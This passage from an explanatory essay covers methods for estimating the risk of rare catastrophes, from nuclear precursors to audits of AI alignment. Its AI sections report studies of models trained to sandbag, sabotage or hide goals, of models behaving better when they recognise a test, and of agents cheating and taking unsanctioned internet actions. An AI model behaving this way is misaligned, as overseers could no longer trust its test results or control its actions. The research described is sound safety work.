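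Littlewood and Strigini also considered the other evidence an engineer might offer. A good development process helps a little. If it has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, an evaluator who began with no view should still give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of not being reliable enough. Running several independently written versions and taking a majority vote also helps, but less than one would expect, because different programmers' versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Combining all this evidence justifies a stronger claim, but still not a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

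*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini's look back at the debate, argues that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. It rejects some readers' view that the earlier paper set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Cheap computers have since made far longer simulated tests possible. With these tests, the doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and would detect a failure.

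Extremely reliable systems are possible. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by running many copies for years and surviving the failures. A developer whose system could cause a one-shot catastrophe needs that evidence before the system's first serious failure.

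### Do survivors underestimate the danger?

Natural catastrophes have at least left a long record. Geologists can look for traces of giant eruptions and impacts going back millions of years. But nobody could find a past event that had wiped out their own ancestors, so some researchers think the record is misleading.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase for the set of histories that no one survives to observe. In their simplest example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting over a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption and 5 have an eruption that humanity survives. Only 5 of the 55 histories with survivors, or about 9%, therefore include an eruption, so the true chance is 5.5 times as high as the survivors' records suggest. This ratio grows without limit as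 the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero.

Physicists had argued that particle accelerators are unlikely to trigger a collapse that destroys the planet, because cosmic rays with more energy than any accelerator can produce have been striking the Earth and Moon for billions of years. Ćirković and colleagues object that the planet's survival can't count as evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe it if the planet had been destroyed.

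Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors don't know beforehand whether their planet is dangerous, and their survival is a reason to think it is a safer one. The table below illustrates this by comparing 100 dangerous planets, each with a 50% chance of an eruption, with 100 safer ones, each with a 10% chance. Life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption on either kind.

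| Outcome | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 50 | 90 |
| Eruption, life survives | 5 | 1 |
| Eruption, life ends | 45 | 9 |

Suppose the inhabitants of one planet find no trace of an eruption in its rocks. Of the 140 planets like this, 50 are dangerous and 90 are safer, so the odds are 90 to 50 that theirs is a safer one. An observer on another world, who is in no danger, would get the same odds from the same rocks. If the inhabitants do find an eruption, the odds are 5 to 1 that their planet is dangerous, and the distant observer's odds are the same, at 50 to 10. The survivors' record omits the fatal eruptions, but survival is more likely on safer planets, and the two effects cancel out.

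Thomas compares the mistaken argument with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, catching only big fish is weak evidence about how many small ones are in the pond. But if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish. The conclusion should rest on all the evidence, even though the angler could never have caught a small fish.

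Thomas has the stronger case because his argument uses only the ordinary rules for updating on evidence, while the opposing argument needs a reason to ignore the fact that we survived. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier critique, also concludes that the simple estimate is probably fine, but concedes that many clever people disagree and may have seen something it missed.

A long record is still useful evidence about natural hazards. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 67,000. The dispute over survivorship bias hardly matters for new technologies, because a record of ten or twenty years is very weak evidence either way. Evaluators can also avoid the dispute by using evidence that doesn't depend on Earth's survival. Ćirković and colleagues themselves note that telescope searches now matter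 more than craters for estimating the risk from asteroids.

### Near misses in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators study *precursors*, or near misses, to learn how likely meltdowns are without waiting for them to happen. These are observed events that would have caused a meltdown if further safeguards had failed. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, which held the pressure.

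An analyst assumes such a fault has occurred and multiplies the chances that each remaining safeguard would have failed. As a hypothetical example, if the lining had a 1 in 10 chance of bursting before anyone noticed, and emergency cooling had a 1 in 50 chance of failing after that, the fault had a 1 in 500 chance of damaging the reactor core.

Adding up many precursors gives a rate. Suppose a country's reactors have run for a combined 2,000 years without core damage, and analysts have recorded 40 precursors:

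| Precursors | Chance of core damage from each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |
| 9 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 1 in 500 | 0.0020 |
| 40 | | 0.0032 |

Dividing 0.0032 by 2,000 gives one case of core damage in about 625,000 reactor-years. The rule of three, which uses only the absence of accidents, can't rule out a rate as high as one in 667. Precursors are therefore much more informative than the absence of accidents alone, but this hypothetical estimate depends heavily on a single event. If emergency cooling would have failed 1 time in 5 in that event, the estimated rate rises more than sixfold.

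Safeguards can fail together, as when an earthquake cuts both the main and backup power. Multiplying their separate chances of failure would then greatly underestimate the chance of losing both. Analysts also have to record every fault that meets their criteria, not just those that look ominous after an accident.

A harder problem is that analysts can only include the routes to disaster they have thought of. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a faulty fuel system. When the researchers left out whole branches, people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. Nobody has the experience of a one-shot catastrophe that drivers have of cars that won't start. AI incidents can serve as precursors only if analysts can say which safeguards remained and how often those would fail.

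### Asking experts

When there are no relevant events to count, an evaluator can ask people to estimate probabilities. The largest attempt to do this for human extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its participants were specialists in the various risks and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting events months or a few years ahead. They made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their numbers.

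The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. Months of argument did little to narrow the gaps between the groups' estimates.

It isn't obvious whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. Experts know more about the subject, but people who think a risk is large are more likely to spend their careers on it. Superforecasters have proven records, but they earned them on questions that resolved soon and often had a useful base rate. The organisers couldn't pay anyone for being right about extinction, so they rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers. This encourages people to think carefully, but it doesn't measure whether their forecasts about extinction are accurate.

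The gap matters for funding. Suppose a research programme would remove one-hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI. In a population of 8 billion, it would avert an expected 2.4 million deaths using the specialists' median, and about 300,000 using the superforecasters'. The first figure is about eight times the second, a ratio similar to that between the two estimates for COVID-19 vaccines. But epidemiologists can narrow their gap with better death records and better estimates of fatality rates, and no comparable data exist for extinction. The one-hundredth reduction is also a guess, and probably a less reliable one than either median.

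Elicited probabilities still help determine whether a decision depends on the disagreement. If a project is worth funding at 0.38%, the funder doesn't need to know who is right.

### When the possible loss has no limit

Some people argue that the exact probability of a disaster hardly matters when so much is at stake. The economist Martin Weitzman gave a rigorous version of this idea in a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change. As a simplified example, suppose a disaster has a 1 in 10 chance of costing $10 billion, a 1 in 100 chance of costing $200 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $4 trillion, and so on, with each outcome a tenth as likely as the last but 20 times as costly. These outcomes add $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion to the expected loss, and each further outcome adds twice as much as the one before. The total grows without limit, and the least likely outcomes account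 for most of it.

Weitzman reached a similar result from standard economic assumptions. Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−*η*) to someone who consumes *C*, where *η* is a positive number. The extra unit is worth more to poorer people, and its value grows without limit as *C* approaches zero. To decide how much to pay now for one guaranteed extra unit in the future, a planner averages this value over the possible future levels of consumption.

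If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal curve with a known spread, the average is finite. But researchers have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for that uncertainty gives the curve *fat tails*, so the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. The average is then infinite, and the planner should apparently give up almost everything today for a little more security.

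William Nordhaus, another economist, objected that the result depends on the value of consumption rising without limit as people approach ruin. People don't act as if it does, because they accept a small risk of death for a modest benefit whenever they drive to a shop. If the loss has a limit, the sum is finite. In the illustration, stopping at $80 trillion gives an expected loss of $15 billion, and stopping at $1,600 trillion gives $31 billion.

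This is a good objection to the infinite answer, but it makes the result depend on where someone chose to stop. Weitzman's argument is a sound warning against ignoring the tail, but it doesn't help an evaluator choose between projects. If the loss is infinite, a project that lowers the risk by 1 in 10 and one that lowers it by 1 in a billion both have infinite value. A funder would do better to compare how much each project reduces the risk per dollar, although no one can infer that reduction from years without a catastrophe.

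### The ozone layer

The destruction of the ozone layer would have been unprecedented, and it would have left little chance to try again because the chemicals responsible last for decades in the atmosphere. Researchers can still estimate what the Montreal Protocol prevented. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which production of these chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, two-thirds of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2065.

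They could do this because the chemistry is known. Laboratory experiments show how chlorine destroys ozone, and scientists had watched it happen over Antarctica. The model's chemistry therefore has to match observed events, even though the full catastrophe never happened.

What people would have done without a treaty is much less certain. Over 80 years, growth of 3% a year multiplies production more than tenfold, while growth of 1% only about doubles it. Even without a treaty, governments might have acted once the damage became obvious. The simulation is therefore better evidence of the effects of unlimited production than of whether people would have allowed it.

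In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues extended the estimate to plants, which ultraviolet light damages. They found that without the Protocol, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. Each causal step that an evaluator adds needs its own evidence, and the range is wide partly because researchers know less about how plants respond to extreme ultraviolet light than about how chlorine reacts with ozone.

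### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer problem had something closer to a comparison group. Some countries and many small firms spent far less on repairs than the United States or Britain, and they didn't suffer widespread failures either. Critics concluded that much of the money had been wasted.

Comparing countries by how much they spent makes the repairs look less valuable than they were, because countries that spent less also benefited from repairs made elsewhere. A software company that corrected its product for American customers usually sold the same version in Italy. If a country bought 80% of its software from companies that had already fixed it, only the remaining 20% was at risk, however little the country spent. Vaccination protects unvaccinated neighbours in a similar way. Countries that spent less also tended to depend less on computers, and those that started late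 could copy methods that others had paid to develop.

Some of the faults were real. After the date changed, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so it gave some of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But a few real faults don't show that every repair was worth its cost, or that waiting to fix the other faults until they failed would have caused a catastrophe.

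The verdict is still disputed, but evidence could narrow the disagreement. A researcher could compare organisations that started with the same faulty software and differed only in whether they fixed it before or after it failed. That would at least show what the early repairs saved, without having to guess how the whole world would have coped without them.

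## Testing alignment methods on planted failures and real incidents

Alignment researchers can't wait for a powerful AI system to act against its users to find out whether a safety method would have prevented it. Instead, they can train a model to have a known, milder fault and check whether the method finds or removes it. This *planted-failure test* is the counterpart of testing a BioWatch detector with a harmless substitute for a pathogen.

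Researchers who plant a fault know what a good method should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that with naturally occurring misbehaviour, the truth is often unknown. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, the model may be fine or the audit may be poor.

A careful test has six steps:

1. Plant the fault, and check that the model shows it when it should and not otherwise.
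2. Check that the model is still normal in other respects.
3. Prepare some fault-free models, including a few with harmless oddities that might attract suspicion.
4. Give all the models to a blind team, which doesn't know which ones are faulty, and fix its time and tools.
5. Record both the faults it misses and its false alarms.
6. Repeat the test with faults unlike those that the method's developers worked with.

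If the test included no fault-free models, a team could get a perfect score by calling every model faulty. The last step matters because a method tuned to catch ten known faults may catch only those ten.

### Blind audits

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early test of this kind at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They trained a model to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that recommended films. Three of the four teams that investigated the trained model found its hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But the teams had no fault-free models to examine, so the test couldn't measure how often they would have reported a fault where there was none.

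*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added fault-free models as a control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took part in the work. One team prepared five models. Two were *sandbagging*, or hiding abilities during tests, and the other three were fault-free but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, a second team, which wasn't told which models were which, had classified only one correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three fault-free ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

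Removing the fault proved easier than finding it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved the fault-free models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That may not matter to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do.

Anthropic got a much better result in January 2026. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two fault-free ones. A human auditor, working with an automated one, classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries of thousands of transcripts left out the few incriminating ones.

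The difference probably arose mainly because these saboteurs had no training in concealment, whereas Taylor and colleagues' models were built to fool the auditors. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. That seems reasonable, but their results are little evidence of whether the audit would catch a model that hides its intentions.

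Five models is also a very small sample. An auditor who wrongly flags 78% of fault-free models would have about a 5% chance of clearing both fault-free models in the sample. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would have about the same chance of catching all three.

False alarms matter even more when real faults are rare, as with BioWatch. In Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, human auditors flagged 51% of audits of sabotaged research and 31% of audits of honest research. At those rates, if only 1% of research were sabotaged, about 1.6% of their flags would be correct.

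### The way researchers plant a fault changes the result

AuditBench is a set of 56 faulty models, which makes its results less dependent on luck. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 faults, such as flattering users or inventing citations, in four ways each. Their auditor is an AI agent, so they can repeat every audit 16 times, whereas human auditors can't start afresh once they know the answer. The agent identified the fault in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. However, it could make ten guesses per run, so a successful run might include nine wrong answers, and the set has no fault-free models.

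The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the fault. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 additional tools than with conversation alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A funder who saw results only for the easiest group could pay for a tool that gives little or no benefit on the hardest.

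Even a copy of the same fault can give different results. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the model with the hidden objective from a different base model, using simpler training. Two ways of questioning the original model had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but both revealed almost nothing when used on the copy.

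Planting a fault can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. These models scored only 86% as well as the original model in conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from normal reasoning. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler training method, which largely repaired the damage. One tool for reading a model's internal activity then improved most on the models that had recovered most. A tool can therefore do badly in a test partly because the test model is damaged.

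Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn of the opposite bias. Narrow training may leave traces that make a planted fault easier to find than one that develops naturally. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

### Removing failures that models already have

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used ten failures that small public models already showed rather than planting new ones. These included deception, unsupported claims and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on the faulty model and seeing the scores.

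The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks so that a method scored zero overall if the model's score on any one of them did not improve. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

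For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

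Chen and colleagues say the comparison is not direct because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the humans couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is partly due to luck. For example, if all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. The study is stronger evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply than that their ideas are better than people's.

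Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck. Chen and colleagues did not report any of the 39 methods as a success.

These failures are natural, but each already had a benchmark. A failure that could cause a one-shot catastrophe might be new, or too rare to show up in tests, and the agents would then have no score to improve.

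### When a model recognises the test

Models can often detect when they are being tested, and larger models do it better, according to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Announced exercises have a similar problem because participants know they are being tested.

A useless training method can look excellent if it makes a model better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises half of its tests, it misbehaves in 5% of them. If new training happens to raise the share it recognises to 95% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, while the rate in real use stays at 10%.

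AI models may already have behaved better because they recognised a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that rarely misbehaved in tests but did so more often when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) concludes that evaluators should now assume a model may be trying to detect the test.

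Other evidence is more reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a finding that when models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) made audits more realistic by using instructions, tools and code from real use. The audits' realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly. This suggests that recognizing the audits had little effect on how often the models cheated, although many of the audits were probably still easy to spot.

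The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that it may be harmless for a model to suspect it is being tested in some cases. A model might suspect a test whenever it gets a high-stakes task. If it would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, the test still represents real use. This is a good argument when the task itself causes the suspicion, but it doesn't cover clues that appear only in tests, such as an invented company with no customers.

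Evaluators also can't measure a model's recognition of tests just by counting its remarks about them. The model in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) seldom mentioned tests in its reasoning. Yet when the researchers asked, it was more likely to call a situation an evaluation if it had been told that it was being monitored. Anyone who claims that training has reduced misbehaviour should therefore also show that the training hasn't made the model better at recognising tests.

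### Counting real incidents

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) gives unusually complete numbers. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Between July 25 and 28, AI agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
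|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most incident reports omit the number of runs, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. Here, the rate is 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no incidents, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 7% for their combined rate, so these results don't show that they are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

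These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent. AISI says that most of the actions came from a single sustained line of activity, and that later agents used material an earlier one had left behind. The rates also don't apply to the public versions of these models, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and some of the tasks contained mistakes that made them harder. AISI can't yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

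A count also needs a *reporting rule*, which specifies what counts as an incident and who looks for incidents. Depending on the rule, AISI's findings could enter a database as one, ten or 19 incidents. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covered the same events, so someone compiling press reports would have to avoid counting them twice. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looks for incidents in open sources. These sources can reveal behaviour that no laboratory has tested for, but they contain only what someone noticed and made public, and they rarely show how many runs went normally.

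More reports can mean more use or better detection, as this illustrative table shows:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 5 million |
| Unsanctioned actions per million runs | 100 | 50 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 100 | 250 |
| Share that someone reports | 20% | 60% |
| Reports | 20 | 150 |

Reports rise more than sevenfold even though the agents have become half as likely to misbehave. AISI found its incident only because a general security alert led staff to review all 122 runs. It is now searching past evaluations for similar behaviour, and any cases it finds will add to the count but won't be evidence that models have become worse.

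An analyst could also treat AISI's most serious case as a precursor. The last safeguard was a person outside the institute who refused an agent's code. If such a person would wrongly accept the code 1 time in 20, that one event would imply a successful attack about once in 2,440 runs under the same conditions. If the acceptance rate were 1 in 5, the figure would be once in 610. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases but gives no probability. A successful attack on one software project would still be many steps from a global catastrophe, and analysts would need a probability for each step.

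### From test results to catastrophe

Researchers who favour planted faults argue that these faults make auditing measurable and repeatable. Sceptics can reply that the measurements describe artificial faults in today's models. Both points are right. A failed test is usually more informative than a successful one. If a method can't find a fault in an intact model that makes no effort to hide it, developers have little reason to trust the method with a model that does try to hide its faults. If the method succeeds, they still need evidence that the planted fault resembles the dangerous faults they want to find.

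Suppose, for illustration, that a method finds 90% of planted faults. An evaluator thinks there is an even chance that dangerous natural faults resemble the planted ones, and that the method would find only 20% of the natural ones if they don't. The chance of finding a dangerous natural fault is then 55%. Improving the method until it finds 99% of planted faults would raise this only to 59.5%, but good evidence of resemblance would raise it to nearly 90%. A funder in this position would learn more from a study of whether planted faults resemble natural ones than from a slightly better benchmark score.

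It isn't clear whether planted faults are harder or easier to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that learns to sandbag on its own might reveal this in its reasoning, unlike one that researchers trained to sandbag, which would make it easier to detect. But it might also adapt and resist attempts to draw out its abilities, which would make it harder. Researchers could collect faults that developers discovered only after releasing a model, then run existing audit tools on copies of the model saved before the discovery. If the tools that do best on planted faults also find most of these, planted faults are a reasonable proxy for real ones.

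Methods also have to work on more capable models. Chen and colleagues took a first step by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, and the two models are close in ability. A stronger test would plant the same faults in several generations of models and give auditors the same amount of time with each. If they found 90% of the faults in the first generation, 75% in the second and 50% in the third, a developer would have good reason not to rely on the method for the fourth.

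## Modelled risk reduction, company ratings and safety cases for AI

An alignment method that finds 90% of planted faults may still avert very little harm, because no AI company may use it or someone else may have been about to publish the same idea. To put a figure on the averted burden, some researchers multiply five estimates:

risk averted = *R* × *s* × *p* × *a* × *n*

*R* is the chance of a catastrophe without the work, and *s* is the share of that risk that the work addresses. *p* is the chance that the work succeeds, *a* is the chance that developers then adopt it, and *n* is the chance that it would not have happened anyway.

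The estimated reduction in risk is usually tiny, so people on internet forums count it in *microdooms*. Averting one microdoom means lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths averted.

### Five uncertain factors

The ranges in this table are illustrative, but none of them is extreme.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low | Evidence that could narrow the range |
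|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.5% | 10% | 20 | Forecasts, which nobody can check in time |
| Share the work addresses | 5% | 30% | 6 | Incidents and precursors, sorted by cause |
| Chance it succeeds | 5% | 30% | 6 | Planted-failure tests |
| Chance of adoption | 10% | 50% | 5 | How often developers adopted similar methods |
| Chance it would not have happened anyway | 10% | 50% | 5 | How close rival groups are to the same result |

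Multiplying the low values gives 0.125 microdooms, or 1,000 expected deaths averted. The high values give 2,250 microdooms, or 18 million expected deaths averted, which is 18,000 times as many. If the project costs $10 million, each expected death averted costs $10,000 using the low values and about 56 cents using the high values.

Few people would choose the lowest value for everything. If the five values vary independently, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, about 90% of the answers lie between 2 and 146 microdooms, which is still a 75-fold spread. The real spread is probably wider, because someone who is excited about a project will probably be optimistic about its success, adoption and originality all at once.

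Settling forecasters' disagreement about extinction, which gets most of the attention, would remove only the factor of 20. The highest answer would still be 900 times the lowest because of the other four factors. Those four concern the research and the companies that might use it, so a funder can at least investigate them.

### Published estimates

One forum model estimates that an additional safety researcher would avert 49 microdooms over a career. It assumes that a field of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with diminishing returns. A simpler version assumes that 10,000 people would lower it by 10 points, with each person contributing equally, and gets 10 microdooms. Both results follow almost directly from a guess about how much the whole field could lower the risk.

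Such estimates can leave out *R*. *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* gives a low estimate of one life saved per year of work and a middle estimate of one life every five minutes, about 25,000 times as many. The low estimate is based on a 1% chance that the field reduces the risk by 1%, and the middle estimate on a 50% chance that it reduces the risk by 5%. The calculation multiplies these figures by the years of life at stake, without a separate term for the chance of extinction, so it is correct only if "5%" means five percentage points. If it means 5% of a 10% risk, the result is ten times too high.

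In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) compared a career in AI safety with donations to GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives cheaply. He estimated that a new graduate would do as much good by doing this work as by donating $5.1 million a year. The calculation assumes that every doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5%. That figure is the bottom of a range that a forum commenter suggested, and Hazem says that nobody has measured it.

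Hazem also used a 0.75% chance of catastrophe, which he attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. Six weeks later, a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25%. The result is roughly proportional to this chance, so the correct number would make it about 33 times as large, or about $170 million instead of $5.1 million. Readers could not have spotted the mistake from the result alone, because both figures are equally hard to check. The member could spot it because Hazem had published his inputs.

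The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research does harm, because it multiplies five positive numbers and so always gives a positive result. In a reply to Hazem, Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. A project with a 60% chance of averting 10 microdooms and a 40% chance of adding 10 would avert 2 in expectation. If the chances were reversed, it would add 2.

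### What the calculation is good for

The five factors help reviewers find out why they disagree. Suppose two reviewers separately value a project at 90 and 9 microdooms, and their inputs differ only in *n*, which the first puts at 50% and the second at 5%. They can then focus on whether another laboratory is already doing the work. If that laboratory is likely to finish later, time-advance credit is a better measure than *n*, which treats the counterfactual as all or nothing.

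The calculation can also compare two projects that address the same danger, because *R* and *s* then cancel out. For example, suppose one project has a 20% chance of success, a 40% chance of adoption and a 30% chance that nobody else would have produced it, which multiply to 2.4%. For the other project, these chances are 30%, 10% and 40%, which multiply to 1.2%. At the same cost, the first project has twice the expected benefit, whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% or 10%.

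In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models that do not need *R* because they count research instead of risk. The unit is a year of research, adjusted for the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. A conference workshop produced an estimated 3,300 such years per $1 million, and a prize competition produced an estimated 390. But a hypothetical, slightly cheaper prize on a topic that the modellers considered ten times as relevant would produce an estimated 9,900, so the comparison is sound only for people who accept the relevance weights.

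### Grading the companies

An evaluator can also rate a company's precautions, much as the GHS Index rates countries. The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators, based on public documents and a company survey. Seven named experts read the evidence and grade each company in six domains, and the institute averages their grades. The experts choose their own weights for the indicators, and individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

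The Future of Life Institute's summary gives these grades for the three highest-ranked companies:

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | B− |

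According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the overall scores were 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The three leaders did best in information sharing and worst in existential safety, the domain most relevant to a one-shot catastrophe, so an average of the two is a poor measure of performance in either.

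Companies dispute some of the evidence in the index. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, for example, deny the American allegations it mentions that they have military ties. A company could also object that the index gives too much credit for paperwork. The institute lists ways in which each company could raise its score "with relatively modest effort", and for several companies the first item is to publish a full safety framework. A company could therefore improve its grade without making its AI any safer.

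The grades have not yet been properly tested against outcomes. The index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the incidents that July could have been a first test. In AISI's cybersecurity runs, the only models that took unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-ranked companies. This doesn't show that higher-ranked companies are less safe, because AISI had switched off the companies' safety filters and a more capable model can do more damage in the same test. Early pandemic comparisons were misleading in a similar way, as countries with good death records looked worse because they counted more of their deaths.

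A fair test would compare serious incidents per million agent runs, with the same reporting rule for every company and some adjustment for capability. Even then, with only nine companies, the correlation between grades and incident rates would have to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to reach the usual 5% significance level.

Some of the index's individual findings are easier to check than its grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlights one such finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Within months, two of the four slowed down anyway. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and that Anthropic delayed new training by six weeks. Anthropic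 said its decision was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI's pause followed several incidents, whereas the old promises were meant to stop development before anything went wrong. Whether a company has made a pledge is therefore a rough guide to what it will do.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, and *Safety Cases* (2024) says that six British industries use them. The stated use matters because an argument that a model is safe inside a sealed test environment doesn't show that it is safe with access to a company's email.

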